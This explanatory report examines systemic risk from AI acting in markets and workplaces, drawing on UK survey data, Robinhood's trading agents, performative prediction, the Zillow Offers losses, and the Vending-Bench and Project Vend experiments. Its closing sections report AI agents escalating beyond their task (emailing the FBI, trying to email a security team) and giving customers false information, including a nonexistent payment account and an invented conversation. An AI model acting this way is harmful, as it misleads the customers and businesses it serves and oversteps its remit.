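# Systemic risks of putting AI to work in markets and workplaces that are poorly understood

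## What does it mean to let AI act in markets and workplaces, and how common is it?

Businesses, public bodies and individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) to trade shares, set prices, assess claims, answer customers and write software. For a long time, most of these systems only produced a forecast or a score, which somebody read before deciding what to do. A growing number now also carry out the decision. A wrong forecast does little harm if nobody acts on it, but a wrong order, price or payment costs somebody money and changes the market or organisation around it, so other people and systems react to the mistake. Systemic risk is the risk that such a disturbance spreads until a whole market, sector or organisation stops working properly.

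Much of the recent change comes from large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text. These models can read and write, and they can carry out tasks when given tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account. An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built around an LLM, that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a chatbot asked whether Ford shares look cheap replies with text, while an agent with access to a brokerage account can look up the price, buy the shares and sell them later.

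An AI system is in operational use when its output takes effect in the world as an order, a price, a payment or a decision. The line between informing and acting is less sharp than this definition suggests.

### One credit line, five stages of use

A bakery that supplies cafés might have a £50,000 credit line, which it uses to buy flour while it waits for the cafés to pay. The bank reviews the limit from time to time and could use AI for that review in five ways.

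A lender could use an AI system only for simulation. The system runs invented or past borrowers through an imaginary recession, and an analyst counts how many default. If the model is wrong, the analyst has wasted an afternoon's work. The analyst can stop the run at any time without affecting any borrower.

When used for prediction, the system might estimate that the bakery has a 6% chance of defaulting over the next year. If the estimate is wrong, the bank bears most of the cost, for instance because it has set aside too little money against losses. Its credit staff can disregard the estimate.

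When AI is used for recommendation, the system proposes cutting the bakery's credit line to £20,000 and a credit officer decides whether to do it. A mistake can now harm the bakery, but only if the officer agrees with the proposal and makes the change, for which the officer is accountable.

With action after approval, the system prepares the cut, including the letter to the customer, and the change takes effect when the officer clicks a button. Engineers call this a human in the loop. If the cut is a mistake, the bakery suffers the consequences. The officer can still stop it, but refusing now takes more effort than agreeing, and people who approve hundreds of such changes a day may not check them closely.

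When the system acts alone, it cuts the bakery's credit line at two in the morning, along with the lines of several thousand other firms whose accounts look similar. The bakery finds out when its payment to the flour mill bounces. Nobody at the bank had a chance to stop that particular cut. Staff can set limits beforehand, switch the system off before it makes more cuts, or restore the credit afterwards, but by then the mill may have stopped delivering.

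Operational use starts at the stage where the system acts after approval. Over the five stages, the harm from a mistake falls first on the analyst, then on the bank, and then on the bakery and the mill. Only the bank can stop the mistake, and its power to do so shrinks over the same stages. A bank can also keep one system at several stages at once. For example, it might let the system raise limits by up to £1,000 without approval but require approval for every cut, which makes it hard to say in a survey how "autonomous" the system is.

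### Two meanings of systemic risk

One bakery's lost credit could become part of a systemic event if many banks' systems cut the credit lines of similar firms in the same week, those firms stopped paying their suppliers, the suppliers drew on their own credit, and the banks responded with further cuts. Financial regulators are concerned about this kind of spread. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee warned that the financing of AI investment, meaning money lent to and invested in AI companies, makes it more likely "for stress in one area to propagate to another". The committee also tied the growing capabilities of AI, including agents, to cyber and operational risks and to deeper connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

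The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

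The two ideas overlap, since the Act also requires that the effects can spread at scale through the chain of products and services that depend on a model. But if every lender adopted the same simple credit formula, it could halt a lending market and still fall outside the Act's definition, because it is not a general-purpose model. A frontier model that helped somebody make a dangerous pathogen would clearly meet that definition, even if every bank and exchange kept working normally. For trading, pricing and office work, the financial meaning is more useful because it directs attention to the links between firms as well as to the power of any single model.

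### Two kinds of ignorance

Calling an AI deployment "poorly understood" can mean two things. The first is that nobody can trace how the AI reaches its outputs. An LLM computes its answers with billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so the bank cannot simply look up why the bakery scored 6%. A firm that buys its system from a supplier may know even less. In 2024, nearly half of the UK financial firms that used AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

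Or they may mean that nobody understands the surrounding market or workplace well enough. The bank may not know what the bakery will do with less credit, which other firms depend on the bakery's payments, or how many rival banks are about to make the same cut.

A firm can make its AI easy to understand and still know just as little about its surroundings. Suppose a bank replaces its AI with a one-line rule that anyone can read, which halves a firm's credit line whenever its monthly receipts fall by a fifth. If every bank adopts the rule, roadworks that empty a high street for a month could halve the credit of all its shops at once, and inspecting the rule at one bank would not have revealed this. It is also common for opaque AI to work in a setting that is well understood. For example, people can't easily tell how a neural network reads postcodes on envelopes, but the postal service knows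 its own sorting system well, and a misdirected letter usually comes back.

The Financial Policy Committee's concern about AI agents is largely about how they interact. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Deposits and investments could then move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every system pursued its intended objective. Better explanations of each model would not remove that problem. The Bank of England is studying it with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, where mistakes do little harm.

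### How far UK financial firms have gone

Some of the most detailed recent figures on adoption come from Britain. On 26 October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey of the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the figures on suppliers. The headline percentages are shares of different things:

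| Finding | Share | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI of any kind | 86% | All responding firms | DIGIT |
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% | Firms that completed the full survey | DIGIT |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% | Firms that completed the full survey | DIGIT |
| Have agents that need approval for certain actions | 22% | Firms that completed the full survey | DIGIT |
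| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% | Firms that completed the full survey | DIGIT |
| Come from third parties | 53% | AI systems that firms rated highly material | Wraight |
| Have deep knowledge of third-party AI systems | 24% | Respondents | Wraight |

Two per cent of 105 is two firms. Press reports have favoured that figure, and it is reassuring as far as it goes, but the 46% deserves as much attention. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules may well do so with nobody approving each step, and the firm then relies on the rules to keep it harmless. So the share of firms that let AI act alone is 2% or something close to half, depending on whether rules written in advance count as human control. (The categories overlap, because one firm can run several sorts of agent.)

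British financial firms have so far used AI agents mainly for office work and very little in markets. The most common uses were office productivity and writing code. Some 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to in the coming year. The share did not exceed 9%, or about nine firms, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even with planned uses included.

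The largest trading firms are also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times story retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The restriction presumably applies to newer, more open-ended systems, since conventional trading algorithms have placed orders without human approval for decades.

Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, though the number of such systems rose. Wraight reports that third parties supplied 53% of them, up from 35% two years earlier, which may make the AI more opaque to the firms using it. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full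 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically. Heavy reliance on the same few suppliers could itself cause failures.

These numbers may be too high or too low, because firms took part voluntarily and reported on themselves. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's notice encouraging firms to respond, confirms that participation was voluntary. Firms that are proud of their AI may have been keener to answer, which would inflate the results, but some firms may not know of every agent inside the software they buy, which would lower them. The share of firms using AI was 58% in 2022 and 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope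 limit such comparisons.

A count of firms is also hard to use for judging systemic risk, because a small broker counts the same as a global bank. AI use is very uneven. The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be trivial for the financial system or quite important to it, depending on which firms they are. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judges that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions.

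International figures look lower at first sight. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon suspects that most of the 21% are financial technology companies with specialised products, whereas a British firm could count towards the 80% with an agent that only supports its staff's decisions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a separate study of 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, describes an industry in mid-transition.

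### Agents in the hands of consumers

Banks have been slow to let agents trade, but one retail brokerage already lets its customers use them. Robinhood (2026), which serves mostly small investors in the United States, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By late September, customers had opened over 150,000 agentic trading accounts. The company then announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. A customer can tell the agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock or to develop and carry out a strategy. A planned feature would let the agent repeat an instruction around the clock.

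In the Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) wrote that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access to trading agents that week, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood itself announced the product as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", and its figure of almost 30 million counts every time an agent uses one of the company's tools, presumably including to look up a price. That is about 200 uses a day for each account with an agent, far more than most small investors trade. These accounts amount to around half of one per cent of the customer base.

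A Robinhood agent can access only the money in a dedicated account, and by default the customer must approve each trade. The customer can turn off this requirement at any time with one tap, which lets the agent trade without approval. A bank would normally have its risk and compliance staff review such a change.

The trading platforms eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, and Roberts thinks the platforms will probably soon offer trading agents directly.

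It is unsettled who pays when a consumer's agent makes a mistake. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and sees a customer who follows the agent's suggestions as much like one who asked the internet or a friend. The Financial Policy Committee listed accountability, liability and compensation among the open questions, and some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published in November, sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) had reported that the FCA planned a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Before anyone can assign blame for a bad payment, a bank has to establish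 which system started it, on whose behalf, and with what authority.

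## Why can an accurate prediction lead to a harmful action?

Suppose the bank in the earlier example is right that the bakery has a 6% chance of default if it keeps its credit line. If the bank cuts the credit line because of that forecast, the bakery may run short of money for flour, and its chance of default might rise to 12%.

### How acting on a forecast changes its accuracy

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, as it does for the bakery, and sometimes that is the aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar point about medical forecasts, which doctors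 use to prevent the predicted illness. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the action helped, so a firm that tracks only accuracy can't tell whether its actions help or harm.

Other people also adapt to the rule. Loan applicants who learn that a lender counts open credit lines can close a few without becoming any better at repaying. Even drivers who aren't trying to manipulate anything can jam the fastest route if they all follow a navigation app to it.

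The cases a firm acts on may also stop resembling its data. A bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so after a few years its repayment records mostly describe people its model favoured. Customers' choices can also cause this mismatch. If a dealer offers to buy any used car at a model's estimate, owners of cars with hidden faults have the most reason to accept, a problem economists call adverse selection. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied how much a firm can learn about the wider population from people who have already reacted to its predictions. In their worst case, the people in the firm's data behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks more accurate than it is.

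### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave these effects a common mathematical form. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or systems act on it. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, but the paper lets the distribution depend on the deployed model and writes it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. A bank that deploys a strict model will see different borrowers and different defaults than a bank with a lenient one.

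Firms usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect new data, fit the model that does best on them, deploy it and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data do not react too strongly to the model. The precise condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. For the loss, which is the penalty for errors, γ is the least sharply it curves upwards and β limits how fast its slope can change. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the forecasts of a firm that keeps retraining will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

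### A worked example

Suppose a bank forecasts how many of every 100 loans will default and charges higher interest when it expects more defaults. The higher interest pushes some borrowers into default, so the actual number averages 10 + e × forecast, where e is the strength of the feedback. If the bank uses squared error, γ and β are equal, and retraining converges when e is between −1 and 1.

If e is 0.5 and the bank first forecasts 10 defaults, 15 loans default. The bank then retrains its model, forecasts 15 defaults and raises its rates. After that, 17.5 loans default on average. The table shows the forecasts for this and other values of e.

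| e | First forecast | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

(A real default rate can't exceed 100%, so in practice something else would end the growth when e is 1.2, such as the bank's failure.)

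*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that forecasts converge more slowly as the feedback nears the limit. The forecast comes within 1 of its final value after four retrainings when e is 0.5, but only after 43 when e is 0.9. A bank that has retrained only once can't tell from its forecasts alone whether they will level off or grow indefinitely, because a rise from 10 to 19, which would level off, looks much like a rise from 10 to 22, which would not.

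The harm is easiest to see when e is 0.5. Once the forecast reaches 20, the bank expects 20 defaults and gets 20, but half of them happen because of the forecast. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), nobody can show that a stable model is suboptimal using only the data it produces. To detect the extra defaults, the bank would need to find out what happens without the higher rates, for instance by charging a random group of borrowers a standard rate.

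Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, meaning far from the lowest possible loss on the data they produce. But minimising this loss doesn't necessarily protect anybody if it counts only prediction errors. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, one group of customers has a 70% chance of buying a product and an equally large group has a 30% chance. A forecast above 50% raises a group's chance of buying, and one below 50% lowers it, by a tenth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable model correctly forecasts about 72.2% for the keener group. The optimal model forecasts 75%, although only 72.5% then buy. It has the lower loss because exaggerated forecasts make customers more predictable.

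In a market, the forecast could be a firm's valuation of an asset, and e would be the change in the market price when that valuation rises by one dollar. e grows with the amount of money that follows the valuation and the number of traders who copy it, and shrinks with liquidity, the ease with which people can buy or sell the asset without moving its price much. If other traders bet against the valuation, e may be negative. The 10 stands for whatever doesn't depend on the forecast, such as the rent a house can earn. Even if the firm doesn't change its model, e might rise from 0.5 to 1.2 if rivals adopt the same one.

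*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analysed the same kind of feedback and reached more hopeful conclusions. A firm can estimate e from two rounds of retraining. In the first row of the table, the forecast rises by 5 and then by 2.5, so e is 2.5/5, or 0.5, and the firm can set its forecast to 20 without further retraining. Hardt also proved that regularisation, a penalty that pulls forecasts towards zero, can control feedback of any strength. If e is 1.2 and the penalty halves each new forecast, the forecasts settle at 12.5.

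But the actual outcome is then 25, twice the forecast. This error may not matter for Hardt's example of a video platform, which mainly needs to know which videos are better than others, but the forecast would be little use to a firm that buys assets at the forecast price. Hardt acknowledges that the estimate of e also becomes unreliable if the feedback changes over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory assumes people react to each new model as if it were the first, so it leaves out lasting effects, such as a borrower's bankruptcy caused by last year's model.

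### Older forms of the idea

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt traces related ideas to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting. The best-known version is the Lucas critique of 1976, in which Robert Lucas argued that governments could not judge a new policy with statistical models of how people had behaved under the old one, because people change their plans when policy changes. For example, unemployment might have been low in years of high inflation. If a government then raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages, and the jobs might not appear.

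Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once monetary authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg and colleagues count the loan applicants who game a credit model as an example of the law, but not the drivers who jam the fastest route, since they aren't trying to manipulate anything.

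The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which a theory at first became more accurate because people used it. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price, appeared in 1973. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened that year, and early prices there often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor. They bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which moved prices towards it. MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) argues that the theory helped to create the prices it described, although he also credits other changes, such as lower trading costs. After the crash of October 1987, which many blamed partly on portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy derived from the same theory, option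 prices moved away from the formula and stayed away. A test in the early 1980s would have found the formula very accurate and given no sign that prices would later diverge from it.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs property websites in the United States and publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it also began buying homes through a service named Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to owners, renovated the homes and resold them. An overestimate of $20,000, which costs nothing to a neighbour who is only curious, costs Zillow $20,000 if it buys the home at that price.

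The new business also needed a harder forecast. Chief executive Rich Barton explained on Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the company had to predict prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. It had tested the idea with historical data and "countless simulations". In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76% on the homes it sold, well outside the target. By November it expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter.

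Zillow bought homes much faster in the second of those two quarters. It bought 3,805 in the second quarter of the year, according to *Zillow Comes Unglued, Lost $1.4 Billion on Flipping Houses since 2019* (Richter, 2021), and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow paid $350,000 for one home, listed it almost immediately for $366,000, found no buyer for three months and sold it for $329,000 (Fortune, 2022).

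On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. In its annual report, Zillow put the full-year write-downs at $407.9 million and the pre-tax loss of its Homes segment at $881.5 million. It sold 15,436 homes that year.

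### What went wrong at Zillow?

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Barton said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". On the Zillow call, chief financial officer Allen Parker said the company's forecasts had lagged behind rapidly rising prices in early 2021. He said prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly, and Zillow had agreed to pay more than it could recover. The market did slow quickly. According to Fortune (2021), annual growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3% later.

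But at least one competitor anticipated the slowdown. Redfin began to lower its offers in March 2021, and its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price, according to RealTrends (2021). It sold only 388 homes that quarter, and a business that small is much easier to adjust. It closed its home-buying service in November 2022. Opendoor, the largest home-buying company, bought 15,181 homes in the quarter when Zillow bought 9,680, and it forecast further growth (RISMedia, 2021). So the difficult market of 2021 did not force every buyer out.

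Another explanation is that sellers had information the model lacked. If three equally common types of home look identical in the data but are worth $290,000, $300,000 and $310,000, a model that values them all at $300,000 is right on average. But if the buyer offers that price and owners know what their homes are worth, only owners of the two cheaper types accept, and the buyer loses an average of $5,000 on each home it buys.

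Zillow was exposed to this problem because only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer ended up selling to it, so those who sold could differ a lot from those who didn't. Zillow warned in its annual report that its pricing model might miss details such as a home's position on a hill, although it also inspected homes in person. The Zestimate's published accuracy depends partly on sellers' knowledge too, because the final estimate takes the asking price into account. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are* (2024), a blog post quoting Business Insider, reports that about 94% of listed homes in Austin sold for within 10% of the final Zestimate. When Zillow's model ignored the listing, only about 66% did. Zillow has said that most of the homes it bought were not yet for sale, so it often had no asking price to learn from.

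Adverse selection alone can't easily explain the timing of Zillow's losses, because owners also knew more than Zillow in the spring, when it was making money. The problem may have grown worse as the market cooled and out-of-date offers began to look generous. Zillow's accounts don't separate losses from adverse selection from those caused by ordinary forecast error.

Managers also made choices that increased the losses. Parker said the company had decided to speed up its purchases after a good first quarter. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), investors suing Zillow allege that it had purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under a programme named Project Ketchup. Purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates, which led many to turn down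 its work and left unrenovated homes piling up.

A 7% increase on a $350,000 home is $24,500, close to the roughly $25,000 Zillow lost on the average home it sold, before interest, according to The Real Deal (2022). The match may be a coincidence, since 7% was the alleged maximum and many homes may have had a smaller increase or none. The allegations are also unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

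Together, the lagging forecasts and the decision to buy faster probably explain most of the loss. The forecasts made Zillow's offers too high, and faster buying increased the number of homes it overpaid for. If the investors prove their case, the loss will look less like a failure of the algorithm and more like the result of managers overruling it because its estimates were too cautious for their growth targets.

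The Zillow case is weaker evidence that an AI's trades can distort a whole market. Fortune thought that Zillow had probably helped to bid up prices but was unlikely to have moved the national market on its own, and Zillow disputed that it had competed with ordinary buyers. Its 9,680 purchases were less than 1% of US home sales in that quarter, although its share was higher in the cities where it was active. The feedback was clearer inside the company. Zillow bought more homes than it could renovate and resell on schedule, so it held them for longer and had to forecast prices further ahead.

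Barton told investors that Zillow could have fixed its forecasting in most markets. But the business needed to be perhaps ten or twenty times larger to offer competitive prices, and at that size another bad forecast could have endangered the whole company.

### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback can also make prices more accurate. If a share trades at $8 and a firm correctly values it at $10, the firm's purchases push the price towards $10. If the firm is wrong, better-informed traders can sell to it at the inflated price, which brings the price back down and costs the firm money. Losses of this kind ended Zillow Offers after three and a half years.

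The best evidence of self-correction also comes from Zillow. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) examines whether mistakes in the Zestimate spread through the housing market. It uses updates to the algorithm as a natural experiment, because an update can change a home's estimate when nothing about the home has changed. Listings and sales responded significantly to the new estimates. The Zestimate then changed quickly for the listed or sold home and for comparable ones, completing the feedback loop. In simulations, however, disturbances faded after a short time, which corresponds to e between −1 and 1 in the worked example. The result covers estimates that people read before setting their own prices, and feedback could be stronger if algorithms bought and sold the homes themselves.

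*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices will still reflect people's real wants if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or somebody manipulates them all in the same way, their mistakes no longer cancel out and prices become a worse guide to what people want.

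## Why do tests and simulations miss what happens in live use?

Zillow tested its home-buying plan on historical data from before it had made any offers, so the data couldn't show how owners would respond to them. Its staff could have simulated those responses, but the results would have depended on their assumptions about the owners. Any test of an AI system has this limit, because the test contains only what its designers knew or guessed about the market or workplace.

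### Knowledge that never reaches the designer

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) why a designer is likely to know so little. Most of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who each know a few things about their own part of it. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house may soon come up for sale. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things whose differences matter to the person on the spot. People can still coordinate because prices convey the part that others need. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories use less of it without having to know why.

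Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to simulated markets. To simulate customers, the builder would have to know what they want and what they would do at prices nobody has charged yet. Firms have far more data than any planner had in 1945, and an AI system can read millions of receipts. This helps with knowledge that already exists somewhere, but less with knowledge that people form only when they face a choice. For example, a homeowner may not know the lowest price she would take until a buyer makes an offer.

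Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, pointed to a second gap. People "can know more than [they] can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example is a cyclist, who keeps her balance by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on her speed. She could not state this rule, and learning it would not make her ride any better. This once looked like a firm limit on automation, because programmers can't write down a rule that nobody can tell them. Machine learning has weakened that limit considerably, since neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples without anybody stating a rule. But they need the examples, and much of what people do at work leaves no record. An office's files may contain the email that approved an invoice but no record of the phone call that made it acceptable.

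Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel similarly distinguish "work as imagined", which managers and manuals describe, from "work as done". The difference becomes visible when workers deliberately follow the manual. In July 1968 American air traffic controllers, whose new association complained of understaffing, began to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the rulebook required. They called this Operation Air Safety, and it caused long delays, because at busy times controllers had been letting aircraft fly closer together than the rules allowed. Workers in many countries have used the same tactic, known as working to rule, to pressure employers without striking.

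A simulator built from the 1968 rulebook would have got the capacity of New York's airports wrong, and an AI system that obeyed the rulebook would have reproduced the delays. Some shortcuts are dangerous, and a firm may be glad to have a system that doesn't take them. But the firm still needs to find out which shortcuts the work depends on, and the manual won't list them.

### Are some accidents impossible to foresee?

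Even a designer who understood every part of a system might not foresee how the parts would interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other readings led them to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

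Perrow thought that such accidents come from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one part affects the next so fast that there is little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that any such system will sooner or later have an accident that no one anticipated. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

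Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley responded with cases that seemed to refute Charles Perrow. From the 1980s they studied air traffic control, electricity supply and US Navy aircraft carriers, which were all complex and tightly coupled but remarkably safe. On a carrier, several people check the same thing, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

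Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons, and mostly sided with Perrow. He found a series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent record, and organisations with reasons to play them down. But Perrow's theory is hard to disprove. Nobody has a good measure of complexity or coupling, and if a dangerous system stays safe for thirty years, a believer can always answer that its accident hasn't happened yet. Three Mile Island is also a poor example of an unforeseeable accident. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

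So Perrow probably overstated how often accidents are impossible to foresee. But the Davis-Besse warning came from a live plant, and carrier crews learned much of what they know from thousands of real landings, on equipment that changes slowly. A firm that replaces its AI model several times a year has less time to learn from experience, and some of what it learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

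### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, has run both a simulation of a small business and several real businesses. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an LLM manages an imaginary vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Another LLM writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, day of the week, season and weather.

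Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders and drifted into long exchanges unrelated to selling drinks. In one run, the agent tried to close the business, found that the simulation was still charging the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

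In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

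A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

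Some of this had already appeared in simulation. In Vending-Bench, an agent could lose track of the facts during a long run and then escalate, as in the email to the FBI. Claudius did much the same on 31 March, when it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected that an LLM can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not establish what caused this.

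The discounts were new. In Vending-Bench a customer was a formula, and a formula can't ask for a better price, complain that a colleague paid less or start a craze for tungsten. A model from the same family that had made more than twice as much as a person in the simulation could therefore lose money to a few dozen people with time on their hands. (Even the shop was partly a simulation. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.)

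### What changed when Anthropic improved the shop

Anthropic ran a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and extended the business to New York and London. Claudius also got better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much healthier business, in which loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic made so many changes at once that it is hard to know which ones caused the improvement. The customers, who were staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

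One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. This is compatible with the lesson of the air traffic controllers, because Claudius lacked the years of good habits that a rulebook could disrupt in their case.

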